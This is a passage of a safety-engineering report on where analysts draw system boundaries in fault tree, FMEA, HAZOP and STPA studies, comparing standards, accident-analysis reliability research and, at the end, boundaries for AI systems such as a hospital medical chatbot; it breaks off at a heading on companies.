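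Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used past accidents to estimate how much analysts tend to miss. For the space shuttle, they took a late risk model that included the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and removed those lessons. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* was lost, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three.

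The US government told NASA to stop using Freon when applying insulating foam to the space shuttle's external tank. NASA complied, which led to more debris striking the shuttle and raised the estimated risk of losing the crew by about 80%. An analyst could have included falling foam in a fault tree, but would have had little reason to include a rule about Freon.

Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s had predicted one per 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. Three Mile Island got worse mainly because of poor control-room instruments, which the study had not considered, and Chernobyl began with errors of commission. The fourfold difference is rough because there were only three accidents and the study covered American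 reactors. But if the predicted rate had been right worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%.

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for unknown risks when judging whether a system is safe enough. With a factor of five, a plant that had to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 would need a calculated risk below 1 in 50,000. This is a sensible precaution for a carefully analysed system, but it would not have been enough for the reactor tree that left out the main. That tree's result was about 100 times too low, so even a tenfold margin would have left it about ten times too low.

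## How does FMEA treat interfaces, surroundings and users?

Unlike fault tree analysts, FMEA analysts work forward from a list of parts, so they consider the reactor's water main only if someone has put it on the list. They can use several kinds of diagram to compile this list, which they draw before filling in the worksheet.

### How far an effect travels

Each row of an FMEA worksheet covers one failure mode, or way an item can fail. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) has columns for the item, its function, the failure mode and its causes, its effects, how an operator would notice it, what would compensate for it, and its severity. Analysts consider whether the item could operate too early, fail to start or stop on time, work intermittently, or give too little output or none.

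Analysts record the effects of a failure at three levels. The local effect is on the item itself, the next higher effect is on whatever the item belongs to, and the end effect is on the highest level in the analysis. These levels are relative to the item being analysed. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a fuel valve that cannot open, which is a failure mode to the valve's designer, an effect to the designer of the actuator that moves it, and a cause to the designer of the larger fuel subsystem.

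The choice of top level therefore determines which harms can appear on the worksheet. Suppose the reactor's cooling valve sticks shut. The end effect is a loss of cooling if the analysis stops at the cooling system, or a toxic release if it stops at the plant. Deaths in the town may not appear unless the analysts trace the effects that far.

The Department of Defense tells analysts to rate severity by the worst potential consequence, so a favourable wind would not lower the rating. But if analysts don't know the effects at higher levels of the system, they can rate the effect at their own level. A valve maker who didn't know about the reactor could put a stuck valve in the lowest category, which is for failures that only require an unscheduled repair.

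The wind can enter the analysis again when analysts rank failures by a criticality number, C = βαλt. Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time and β is the probability that the failure leads to the stated loss. Suppose the valve fails once in 100,000 hours, half its failures leave it shut, and a batch takes 10 hours. Then αλt is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If β is 0.5 because the wind often blows toward the town, C is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If β is 0.05 because the wind rarely blows that way, C is ten times smaller, although the valve is the same. The standard leaves β to the analyst's judgement.

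### Diagrams to draw first

In 2019 two car industry associations, AIAG in the US and VDA in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook with a seven-step method. *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC), lists defining the analysis boundaries among the most important changes to the first step. It lists the block or boundary diagram for the second step of a design FMEA.

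This diagram shows the parts inside the boundary, the neighbours outside it, and what passes between them. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the handbook, uses an airbag as its example. The crash sensors, control unit and igniters are in scope. An accompanying table lists the out-of-scope speed sensor and vehicle power supply and describes what they provide. An analyst who did the same for the reactor would list the water main as out of scope and note that it provides the cooling water.

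A later correction to the handbook by AIAG (2020) lets teams instead show the boundary on a structure tree, which breaks the product down into its parts. That makes it easier to miss outside causes, because the tree has no obvious place for something like a water main.

For a more thorough analysis, teams can add an interface matrix, a grid with the same parts along both axes. In each cell they mark whether the two parts touch or exchange energy, material or data. Accendo Reliability's *Adding Clarity to Your FMEA* says that interfaces can contain half or more of all failure modes, though it gives no data. It also includes an exercise with a bicycle diagram that omits at least four interfaces, including the one between the rider and the pedals. The matrix can have similar gaps, because it includes something outside the system only if someone adds a row and a column for it.

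Each interface on the diagram or matrix should correspond to a function in the worksheet, according to Accendo Reliability's *FMEA Q and A*. The analysts then ask how that function could fail.

The parameter diagram is a third tool. It shows an item's inputs, its intended output, its unwanted outputs and the design values that engineers can change. It also shows "noise factors", which influence the item but are not under the engineers' direct control. There are usually five kinds, given here with illustrative examples for the cooling valve:

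- **Variation between pieces:** one valve has a slightly tighter seal than the next.
- **Change over time:** the valve stem corrodes.
- **Customer use, intended or not:** an operator uses the valve to flush the pipes.
- **External environment:** the water in the valve freezes.
- **Interaction with other systems:** a nearby pump shakes the valve loose.

Some interactions are hard to predict. In an Omnex example, two different metals that do not touch can still corrode each other electrically in humid air.

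PTC's *Noise Factors* notes that engineers sometimes choose not to change noise factors that they could change. An STPA analyst would put these factors inside the system, since the designers have some control over them.

Noise factors also end up in different parts of the FMEA. Accendo Reliability uses change over time to suggest failure modes and causes, but treats customer use and the environment as assumptions the team makes before starting the analysis. An assumption has no row in the FMEA, so nobody has to rate it or act on it. The team could add a row for what happens if the assumption is false.

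Omnex advises teams to consider reasonable causes and leave out extreme events. This saves time, but someone has to decide what counts as extreme. Very low pressure in the water main might seem extreme to the plant's engineers but fairly ordinary to the water company.

### Two rows for the cooling valve

The reactor here has its original single cooling valve, and all the details are illustrative. The valve has at least four interfaces:

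| Type | Interface | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bolts between the valve and the pipe | Hold the valve in place without leaking |
| Energy | Electricity for the valve's motor | Supply enough power to move the valve |
| Material | Water from the main | Deliver enough water to cool the reactor |
| Data | Commands from the computer and position signals back | Carry each command and report the valve's true position |

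The next table shows two rows of the worksheet, turned on their sides to make them easier to read.

| | The valve | The interface with the water main |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Open when the computer commands it | Deliver enough water to cool the reactor |
| Failure mode | Stays shut | Delivers too little water |
| Cause | Corroded stem | Heavy use by other customers |
| Local effect | No water passes through the valve | Too little water passes through the open valve |
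| Next higher effect | The reactor overheats | The reactor overheats |
| End effect | The plant releases the chemical, and people in the town may die | The same |
| How an operator would notice | The position signal shows that the valve is shut | The position signal shows nothing wrong |
| Action | Have the computer keep the catalyst valve shut until the water valve opens | Add a flow meter, and have the computer close the catalyst valve if the flow is too low |

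An analyst could find the first failure by going through the parts of the valve, but not the second, because every part of the valve is working. The second is on the worksheet only because someone listed the water as an interface. Analysts who follow the Department of Defense's standard should find it, since the standard defines interfaces as outside systems that the system needs, such as those that supply power or cooling, and requires analysts to identify their failure modes too.

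Someone still has to take responsibility for the second row. Quality Digest argues that a team should look for causes within its own control instead of just assigning them to a supplier or a lower-level part. Accendo Reliability advises a company that buys most of its components to analyse the interfaces itself and review suppliers' FMEAs for critical parts. It also suggests including critical suppliers in interface discussions on a "need-to-know basis". This protects trade secrets, but the company may not realise what its valve supplier needs to know.

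### An older worksheet with two more columns

Fault Hazard Analysis was a variant of FMEA for projects that involved many organisations, with one of them responsible for putting the pieces together. Stamatelatos and colleagues say it was especially good at finding faults that crossed from one organisation to another. Its worksheet had the usual columns for a component's failure modes and their probabilities, but it differed from an ordinary FMEA in three ways:

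- Analysts followed each effect up to a relevant interface.
- They named any upstream component that could command or start the fault.
- They listed the operating and environmental conditions to which the component was sensitive, with thresholds.

The last two correspond to command faults and secondary faults in fault tree analysis. For the cooling valve, the upstream component is the computer, and the sensitivities might include freezing, grit and low inlet pressure.

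The valve supplier in the Sub-STPA example knew that the valve passed very little water below a certain pressure, but nobody had asked. A column for sensitivities would have let the supplier record this without knowing anything about the reactor. The organisation integrating the components could then have compared the figure with the pressure in the main. It would also have had to trace the effects beyond the interface, because a supplier who stopped there would not have reached the toxic release.

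Engineers generally no longer use Fault Hazard Analysis under that name, though some extended FMEAs include its ideas. The extra columns seem well worth the effort for any part whose maker does not know where it will be used.

### Where the users are

Users can appear in an FMEA as noise, when the team considers how people might use or misuse the product. They can also appear as one side of an interface. Relyence, which makes FMEA software, has a separate "human-machine" interface type in its boundary diagrams, for things like pedals and keyboards.

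FMEA also counts users among the people a failure might harm. In the AIAG and VDA handbook, the highest severity rating covers harm to drivers, passengers, other road users and pedestrians. In a process FMEA, which analyses how a factory makes something, this rating also covers workers. The first printing gave acute risks to workers the top rating of 10 and chronic ones only 8, but AIAG's corrections removed this distinction.

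Analysts doing a process FMEA rate each effect for their own plant, the plant that receives the product and the end user, and use the highest rating. None of these categories covers the town downwind of the reactor. That omission is reasonable in the AIAG and VDA handbook, which was written for the car industry, but a chemical company using the same form would need to add a rating for effects on its neighbours.

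A process FMEA also includes workers as possible causes of failure. Analysts break the process into steps and list the people, machines, materials and environment involved in each. In the handbook's example, a worker greases a bearing with a greasing device, and the environment is the cleanliness of the workplace. Analysts could treat "start the process" at the reactor as a step and ask how the operator might do it wrongly. This is narrower than STPA's treatment of the operator as a controller, because the FMEA worksheet has no column for what the operator believes.

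Finally, users may have to intervene when the system fails. The Department of Defense tells analysts to record what an operator could do to limit a failure's effects, and to consider what would happen if the operator did the wrong thing. The AIAG and VDA handbook has a supplement on monitoring and response, which analysts use to judge whether the system or the driver would react in time. SAE International (2021) includes a similar supplement in its FMEA guide. The handbook's first printing described the time available as the maximum time before a hazardous event, and AIAG corrected this to the minimum. For example, if the reactor could take anywhere from 4 to 20 minutes to overheat, the operator should count on having only 4 minutes to respond.

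### One failure at a time

FMEA analysts assume that each failure is the only one, so they do not normally consider combinations. How much this omission matters depends on the design. In one of Stamatelatos and colleagues' examples, two amplifiers run in parallel and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Nine in ten failures are open failures, which are harmless while the other amplifier works. The analysts treat the rest as disabling the system, so the chance that a single failure disables it is about 2 in 10,000. The chance that both amplifiers fail open is less than 1 in a million, so ignoring it makes little difference.

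In the reactor with two cooling valves, the valves can cause a loss of cooling only if both fail, and the same assumption leaves that case out. An analyst could therefore mark each valve as harmless. Failure of the water main, however, is a single failure that disables both valves, and FMEA is well suited to finding it once the main is on the list.

Practitioners can extend FMEA to pairs of failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a Double Failure Matrix for a fuel system with two parallel lines, each with two valves. Each valve can fail open or closed, which gives eight single failures, none of which stops the fuel or prevents the crew from shutting it off. Two different valves can fail together in 24 ways, six of which either stop the fuel or prevent shutoff. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 19,800 with 100 valves, so the matrix suits only small systems unless software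 does the analysis.

The Department of Defense has a rule that takes less work. Analysts consider a second failure when nobody would notice the first, and when they assess a backup, they also assume that the failure that made it necessary has happened. Analysts can also use FMEA and fault trees together. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend FMEA as a check on a fault tree, but warn against building a tree by combining FMEAs, because an FMEA does not show how its causes relate to each other.

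They also warn that the exercise is "completely futile" if filling in forms replaces analysis. They think it foolhardy to expect one analyst to find every fault in a complex system, and recommend a well-coordinated team. The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, lists among the method's advantages that a single analyst can do the work. One analyst may be enough for a simple valve, but is unlikely to know both the valve and the city's water supply.

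Even a team can fill in forms mindlessly, so many practitioners also want a trained facilitator. As a more specific safeguard, the Department of Defense requires the final report to list every item the analysts left out and why.

The 1980 standard also does not apply to software. An analyst who followed it could examine the reactor's computer as hardware and still miss a program that opens the valves in the wrong order.

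### Choosing nodes in HAZOP

In a HAZOP study, a team divides the system into sections and considers how each could depart from what its designers intended. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) allows a section to be physical, such as a piece of equipment, or logical, such as a step in a sequence. Chemical engineers call the sections nodes. These are usually pipes and vessels, according to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, but they can also be control loops or steps in a procedure.

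For the reactor, the team might choose the pipe between the main and the cooling jacket as a node. It would then consider "less flow", and low pressure in the main would be an obvious cause. The team doesn't need to have listed the main beforehand, because it starts from what should happen in the pipe instead of from the parts that could break.

Large nodes save time, but the team may miss some of the ways an accident could happen. Some teams study one of several similar pipes and let it represent the others. Primatech warns that these teams may overlook a common cause that disables all the pipes at once, such as low pressure in a shared main.

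## Do standards say where the boundary goes, and do analysts agree?

HAZOP teams choose their own nodes, and engineers working under official safety rules have nearly as much freedom over the boundary. The rules usually specify what to document about a system and who has to approve it, but seldom what belongs inside the boundary. *Setting a Safety Boundary*, a guide for engineers preparing safety cases, says that there is no prescribed method and that engineers have to work out the boundary afresh for each system. It advises them to get the customer's agreement and record it.

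### What engineers have to record

European railways follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*. Anyone who wants to change part of the railway, such as a train operator, manufacturer or maintenance company, is the "proposer" and has to consider the effect on safety. The regulation defines the system as the part of the railway that the proposer is changing, so the change provides a starting point for the boundary.

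US military programmes use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which defines a system as the hardware, software, people, facilities, services and other things needed to perform a function in a stated environment. The table compares the two.

| | EU railway regulation | US military standard |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers record | The system's purpose; its functions and elements, including people where relevant; its boundary and the systems it interacts with; its interfaces; its environment; safety measures and requirements; the assumptions that limit the assessment | Hazards from hardware, software, interfaces, intended use and operating environment, over the whole life of the system. Some optional tasks add a description of the system, the boundaries of its subsystems and the assumptions behind each analysis |
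| Who decides | The proposer, with an independent assessor for significant changes | The government's programme manager and the contractor, within the terms of the contract |
| What triggers a new look | A technical, operational or organisational change | A design change or, once the system is in use, changes to its interfaces, users, equipment, software or missions, and new data on accidents or the system's condition |

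The military standard's requirements depend heavily on the contract. If the contract cites the standard without naming any of the optional tasks, the contractor has to follow only the definitions and general requirements, which do not include describing the boundary. For several of the hazard analysis tasks, the contract can also name items to examine or exclude, so a customer could remove something from the study before the engineers have looked at it.

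The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023 to address harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps, and that officials were considering whether to revise the standard or adopt one from outside government. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited the existing standard in a May 2026 publication.

The railway regulation has a stronger safeguard against a narrow boundary. However proposers define the system, they must also cover how it fits into the whole railway in their risk management. Jovicic (2020) explains this duty in *Clarification Note on Safe Integration*, non-binding guidance for the EU's railway agency. Many people in the industry had thought the duty was only to make the new part technically compatible with its neighbours. Jovicic says they must also check that the part has no unacceptable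 effects where it will be operated and maintained. Some companies had done this more completely than others, which made it hard for one country to accept another's assessments.

Civil aviation developers follow two guides from SAE International, ARP4754B for development and ARP4761A for safety assessment. They start with the aircraft's functions and divide them among its systems, so a system's boundary depends largely on the functions it is given. They also examine "particular risks", such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, which come from outside a system and could disable several systems at once. An analyst who examined such risks for the reactor would have a good chance of noticing the shared water main.

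A newer defence standard, IEC 63187, is still in preparation. Inge and Williams (2023), in *IEC 63187*, describe defence systems whose elements are themselves complex systems, built by different suppliers to different standards. The risk also changes with the context. Inge and Potiron (2024), in *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems*, say that current safety standards do not suit such systems well. Slides published by INCOSE (2024), the professional society for systems engineers, give two reasons: existing standards do not let engineers repeat the same analysis at each layer of a system, and they miss dangerous behaviour that emerges when no subsystem has failed. Voting on the draft of Part 1 closed on 28 November 2025, according to IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), and DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026) lists a German edition that was still a draft in August 2026.

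### People inside, people outside

Official texts give their clearest instructions about people, and they disagree. The Department of Defense tells contractors who analyse a system or subsystem to treat the human as a component that receives inputs and produces outputs. The European Commission lets a railway "system" include people, but it leaves human operators and their actions out of a "technical system", meaning a product and its documentation. (ISO 26262 likewise treats the driver as someone who interacts with the item.)

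This matters because the Commission has numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, engineers need not reduce the risk further once they show that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. Engineers can use a less demanding target if a "barrier", a safety measure outside the system, makes up the difference.

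Suppose the stricter target applied to the reactor's computer, and the plant had a separate emergency shut-off that fails one time in 100. The computer could then be allowed to fail once in 10 million hours, because 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹. This works only if the computer and the shut-off fail independently, which an engineer who studied only the computer could not confirm.

Proposers also take outside barriers into account when they decide whether a change is significant. They consider the worst credible result of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, whether they could monitor it, and whether they could reverse it. They must also add up recent small changes that nobody considered significant at the time. This rule is a good one because a series of minor alterations can make a plant much more dangerous.

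But a proposer who trusts an outside barrier too much may decide that a change is not significant. The regulation then requires only that the proposer document the reasons for the decision, and no independent assessor has to check whether the barrier works. Jovicic takes the stricter view that companies must assess risk and integration whether or not a change is significant.

### Six ways to place the water main

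The texts and handbooks suggest at least six grounds for drawing a boundary. The table illustrates each one with the reactor's water main.

| Ground | Where it comes from | Where the main goes |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' control | Leveson and Thomas | Outside, because the plant cannot control the other customers |
| Purpose | Department of Defense | Inside, because the reactor cannot run safely without the water |
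| The change being made | European Commission | Outside if the plant is replacing its computer, inside if it is switching to a new supply |
| Legal responsibility | European Commission, in its rules for assigning safety requirements | Outside, because the water company runs it |
| Available data | Vesely and colleagues | Inside as a single event, if the company has records of low pressure |
| Feasibility | Vesely and colleagues | Inside if there is time to study it |

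The last two grounds have nothing to do with how dangerous the main is. A lack of pressure records may be a reason to install a gauge rather than to leave the main out. But analysts can't ignore feasibility, because their time and money are limited.

Control and purpose conflict most directly. Suppose the plant is replacing the reactor's computer. Engineers who draw the boundary by control leave the water main outside, assume it will supply enough water, and perhaps have the new computer check the flow. They may never ask how often the pressure drops. Engineers who draw the boundary by purpose include the main and soon learn how repairs, other customers and the fire brigade affect its pressure. But they will also write some requirements that nobody at the plant can carry out, such as "keep the pressure above the minimum".

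The railway regulation suggests using purpose and control for different decisions. Proposers must examine how the system fits into the whole railway, including the parts they don't control. But they may not assign anyone a safety requirement beyond that party's responsibility and control. A company that needs a safety measure it cannot carry out can transfer the hazard to another company that agrees to take it on. The reactor's engineers would use purpose to decide what to study and control to decide who has to act on the results.

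This seems better than using one boundary for both purposes. It would still be hard to apply to the reactor, because the regulation requires companies in the rail sector to cooperate, while the plant and the water company have no common regulator. The plant would probably need a contract with the water company. If the water company refused, the plant would have to rely on what it controls, for example by building a reserve tank.

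### When a law changes the flow of electricity

Europe's electricity grid is a good test of a philosophical objection to drawing boundaries by control. Power companies used to generate, transmit and sell electricity within their own regions. They built lines across borders mainly as a backup, so that neighbours could help each other when something failed. After governments opened the market, different companies took over generation, transmission and sales, and traders began to send large amounts of power along those lines.

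In September 2003 a power line failed on the border between Switzerland and Italy, and a little over half an hour later more than 50 million people in Italy had no electricity. In November 2006 a planned disconnection set off a chain of failures across Europe. In both cases investigators traced the technical events closely, and they also pointed to a new way of using the grid that its original engineers had not designed for.

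The objection has three steps. First, systems engineers usually treat legislation as a limit on which designs they may choose, rather than as part of the system they model. Second, they cannot fix this by adding a box marked "legislation", because they describe the parts of a system by their functions, meaning predictable and preferably measurable relations between inputs and outputs. A law does not fit that description, since its effects depend on what people expect, how they interpret it and what they want. Third, a law can change the physical flow of electricity, so engineers who leave it out may fail even at the technical part of the job. The physical grid also has social effects, since the cross-border lines made international trade possible.

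The first and third steps are convincing, at least for the systems engineering texts of 2002 to 2005 that the objection addressed. The second is too strong as a claim about safety analysis in general. STPA analysts describe a controller by its goals, beliefs and decisions, without needing a formula for what it will do. Leveson's group included Congress in its diagram of NASA on this basis. But the objection still counts against STPA's usual rule for the boundary, because the designers of a power line do not control energy law.

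Railways went through a similar change. Jovicic says European law opened the market and divided the work of the old national companies among many organisations, so no single company is now responsible for safety. The railway regulation partly addresses this by counting a reorganisation as a change if it could affect operation or maintenance. But it applies only to changes made by the industry, so a parliament that breaks up a national railway is not a proposer and does not have to assess the risk under the regulation.

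Engineers who cannot include a law in the system they analyze can at least record their assumptions about it. For example, the designers of the cross-border lines could have recorded that they expected little trade across them. The grid's managers would then have had a specific reason to repeat the analysis when the market opened.

### One emergency, two verdicts

People can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a system is safe. *Setting a Safety Boundary* retells a case from an American hospital, where staff needed drugs for an emergency patient from an automatic dispenser. Somebody happened to be switching the software's safety checks back on after an upgrade, which produced so many messages, one for each type of medicine, that the dispenser slowed to a stop. The screen showed only that a printer was not available. Staff worked out what was wrong, sent runners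 for some of the drugs and found others in the return bins beside the machine, and the patient survived.

The medical staff called the system unsafe because they had nearly lost the patient, but the managers praised it because the patient had lived. According to the guide, the staff had excluded themselves from the system when they judged the dispenser, while the managers had included them. Neither group had said whether the patient was part of the system.

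The boundary probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the managers had also bought the dispenser and hired the staff. But the case shows that leaving the staff out will underestimate the hospital's ability to recover, while including them can make a bad dispenser look good because people keep correcting its errors. An analyst could avoid both mistakes by reporting how the dispenser performs with and without the staff, and how much the result with staff depends on luck.

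### How far accident analysts agree

Researchers have measured agreement among people who analyse accidents, though mostly not on where to draw the boundary. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human factors practitioners in Australia analysed a crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They used three methods:

- **AcciMap:** analysts place causes on levels that run from the equipment up to government, and draw links between them.
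- **CAST:** analysts attach causes to a control structure. The method comes from the same theory as STPA, but its users explain an accident that has already happened.
- **AcciNet:** analysts attach causes to a network of tasks.

The participants had training and a practice session for each method, then an hour to work alone. Four weeks later they did it all again. The researchers compared each person's two attempts. They also took ten of the more experienced participants and compared each one's second attempt with everyone else's.

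They scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(H × R − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

Here H is the number of choices that two analyses share, R is the number of options that both reject, and F and M are the numbers of choices that appear in only one analysis or the other. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The researchers regarded 0.8 as strong.

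| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

None of the three methods came close to 0.8. Agreement between analysts was highest with CAST, where two analysts typically made the same choice 57% of the time. When analysts repeated their CAST work a month later with the same materials, they agreed with their earlier choices about as poorly as they agreed with each other, so differences in background or opinion can't be the only problem.

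The significance tests make the evidence for CAST's advantage over the other methods look stronger than it is. The difference was statistically significant with 90 comparisons for each method. But swapping two analysts in the formula only exchanges F and M, which leaves the score unchanged, so the 90 comparisons count each of 45 pairs twice. All of those pairs also come from the same ten people. The medians are still informative.

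The tasks were also much easier than a real investigation. The researchers gave participants a list of the causes (17 for CAST) and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, so nobody had to decide whether to include Uber's managers or the state government. The researchers expected less agreement if participants had drawn their own diagrams. Few participants were experts in the methods. Only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high, so more training might raise the scores.

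The 2023 paper also summarises three other studies. In one, Hulme and colleagues (2021) used the same procedures to compare participants' results with experts' analyses, and again found only weak to moderate correlations for all three methods. These correlations measure how closely practitioners match experts, who could themselves be wrong.

Goncalves Filho and colleagues (2019) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Analysts using CAST shared 65% of the causes they identified, against 38% for those using AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. With only four analyses, these percentages are rough, but they suggest the choice of method can matter more than the choice of analyst.

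The third study is the most relevant to boundaries. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams apply AcciMap to healthcare. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes, and they agreed more about causes close to the patient and the work than about causes higher up in the organisation. If this pattern holds elsewhere, analysts will agree least about the parts of a system farthest from the equipment, where it is also hardest to decide what belongs in the analysis.

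All four studies concern accident analysis. An investigator knows what went wrong and can work outward from it, whereas an STPA or FMEA analyst has to imagine accidents that may never happen. STPA and FMEA analysts therefore probably agree less than investigators do, particularly about what to leave out. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same description of the reactor, with no boundary marked, and counting how many include the water main.

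### Does STPA find more, or look wider?

Leveson and Thomas claim that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found. They say it also found many more, often involving software or cases in which nothing had failed, and took much less time and money.

They give little support for a claim about every comparison. In a footnote, they say that some of the evaluations were presented at MIT's workshops on the method, and they refer readers to the workshop website. Leveson developed STPA, and people who attend workshops on a method may be more likely to report its successes. These are reasons to be cautious about the word "all", though they don't make the claim false.

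Their best evidence comes from cases where analysts studied a system that had already had an accident, without being told about the accident, and only the analysts using STPA found the cause. This is much better evidence than a count of scenarios, because there is a right answer that the analysts did not choose. A longer list may only contain more duplicates or scenarios that could never happen. The reliability researchers had to count false alarms as well as hits for a similar reason.

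Even a fair count would not show whether the method or the boundary made the difference. For instance, an FMEA of the reactor's cooling valve can find low pressure in the water main once somebody lists the water supply as an interface. If only the STPA analyst found it, that might be because they drew a wider boundary, which users of any method can do.

STPA analysts would keep some advantage even if other analysts used the same boundary. They look for commands that come too early or out of order, which an analyst who asks only how each part can fail may miss. STPA also encourages analysts to draw a wider boundary, because a command on the diagram needs somebody to give it.

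Two studies discussed earlier gave different results. The MIT group that applied STPA to NASA's management found far more risks than NASA's own reviewers did, and apparently little of the difference came from the group's wider diagram. Becker and colleagues found almost the same hazards with HAZOP and STPA in their lane centering study. That comparison covers only broad hazards, while Leveson and Thomas's claim is about the detailed scenarios that cause them. The same team also did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other.

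A better test would give separate teams, equally experienced in their own methods, the same boundary and the same number of hours. Judges who did not know which team wrote each scenario would then remove duplicates and decide which of the rest could happen. Repeating the test with each team free to draw its own boundary would show how much of STPA's advantage comes from where its users draw it.

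## Where have analysts drawn the boundary around AI systems?

Analysts who apply hazard analysis to AI can define the system as the trained model, the product built on it, the company that makes the product, or something as wide as society. In STPA, a hazard must be a state of the system, so this choice affects which hazards they can write down.

### One chatbot at four widths

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not have. A nurse must check its advice, and people blame the nurse for missing the mistake. Suppose a software company sells a chatbot like this to hospitals. However widely we draw the system boundary, the loss is that a patient dies or is injured. The hazards in the table are illustrative.

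| Boundary | Inside | A hazard at this width | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, the text it receives and the text it produces | The model recommends a medicine that is dangerous with another one named in the question | The engineers who train the model |
| Product | Also the app, its filters and its link to patient records | The app bases its advice on an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines | The product team |
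| Company | Also the developers, testers, managers and sales staff | The company sells the chatbot for use with children but has tested it only on adult cases | The company's managers |
| Society | Also hospitals, nurses, patients and regulators | Nurses have more recommendations to check than they have time for | Hospital managers, or a regulator that sets staffing rules |

When the reactor's boundary moved out to include the town, both original hazards stayed on the list. The chatbot's original hazard does not stay on the list when the boundary moves out from the model to the app, because Leveson and Thomas do not count a fault in one component as a hazard. For the product team, a bad recommendation from the model is a component fault, and so one possible cause of a hazard such as the app showing unsafe advice to a nurse.

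To illustrate how much a narrow boundary can miss, suppose nurses ask 100,000 questions a year. Even when its information is correct, the model gives unsafe advice once in every 1,000 answers, or 100 times a year. The list of medicines is out of date 2% of the time, and in one in 20 of those cases the missing medicine makes the advice unsafe, which adds another 100. Rushed nurses catch half of the 200, leaving 100 patients at risk.

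If engineers then cut the model's own errors by 90%, an analyst who studied only the model would report a tenfold improvement, but the number of patients at risk would fall only from 100 to 55. Giving the nurses enough time to catch nine errors in ten, without changing the model, would reduce that number to 20.

### The model by itself

Fairness researchers often draw the boundary around the model. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), almost all proposed measures of fairness in machine learning cover only the model, its inputs and its outputs. The guide describes a "framing trap", in which people fail to model the whole system in which they want fairness to hold.

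Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model meant to direct extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Although they had worried about bias, the model underestimated the needs of Black patients, because Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions. An analyst who looked only at the model's inputs and outputs might have found that it predicted costs well and missed the mistaken assumption that cost reflects illness.

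For the same reason, Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark scores, including those for fairness or alignment, as properties of a component. They accept that good components are necessary, but they don't accept that a good score establishes safety.

### Around the way people build and use a model

STPA's usual rule of drawing the boundary by the designers' control works awkwardly for a machine learning model. Developers choose the data and the design, but they don't directly choose what the model learns. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, ran into this problem when they applied STPA to three very different systems:

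- **Linear regression:** a Dutch project to predict sepsis in premature babies from a fairly simple statistical model, so that clinicians can test for it early.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a Canadian project in which software learns from the results of its actions and sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a person approving each dose.
- **Generative models:** text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

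Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries around activities, such as collecting the data, developing the model and using it, because the people they consulted had limited insight into what a model had learned internally and limited control over it. They drew three boundaries for each system and nine control diagrams in all. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), lets analysts choose a different number.

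Drawing the boundary needed the most care for the image tools because people can use them for almost anything. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. The researchers narrowed it to making and sharing one output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, someone could control the spread of false or harmful images through the prompts, the safety filters or the decision to publish.

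For the sepsis system, the wider view included the clinician. One hazard is that the clinician misdiagnoses the baby, which could happen if they trust an imperfect alert too much or misread it. An audit of the model's accuracy could miss this hazard. The clinician's place in the diagram also depends on hospital policy. If doctors have to use the alerts, the software in effect becomes a controller of the doctors.

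Analysts who split a system into three studies could miss problems that arise between them. Rismani and colleagues reply that commands and feedback connect the diagrams, so analysts can follow a hazard from one to the next. This is reasonable if someone looks for the connections. In their own cases, a common problem was that developers used data another team had collected earlier, and that team received no feedback.

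Their boundaries did not focus on company governance or regulation. They acknowledge that analysts can use the method's flexibility to leave out social factors. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. In these three cases, the lead author did the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them.

### Around the company

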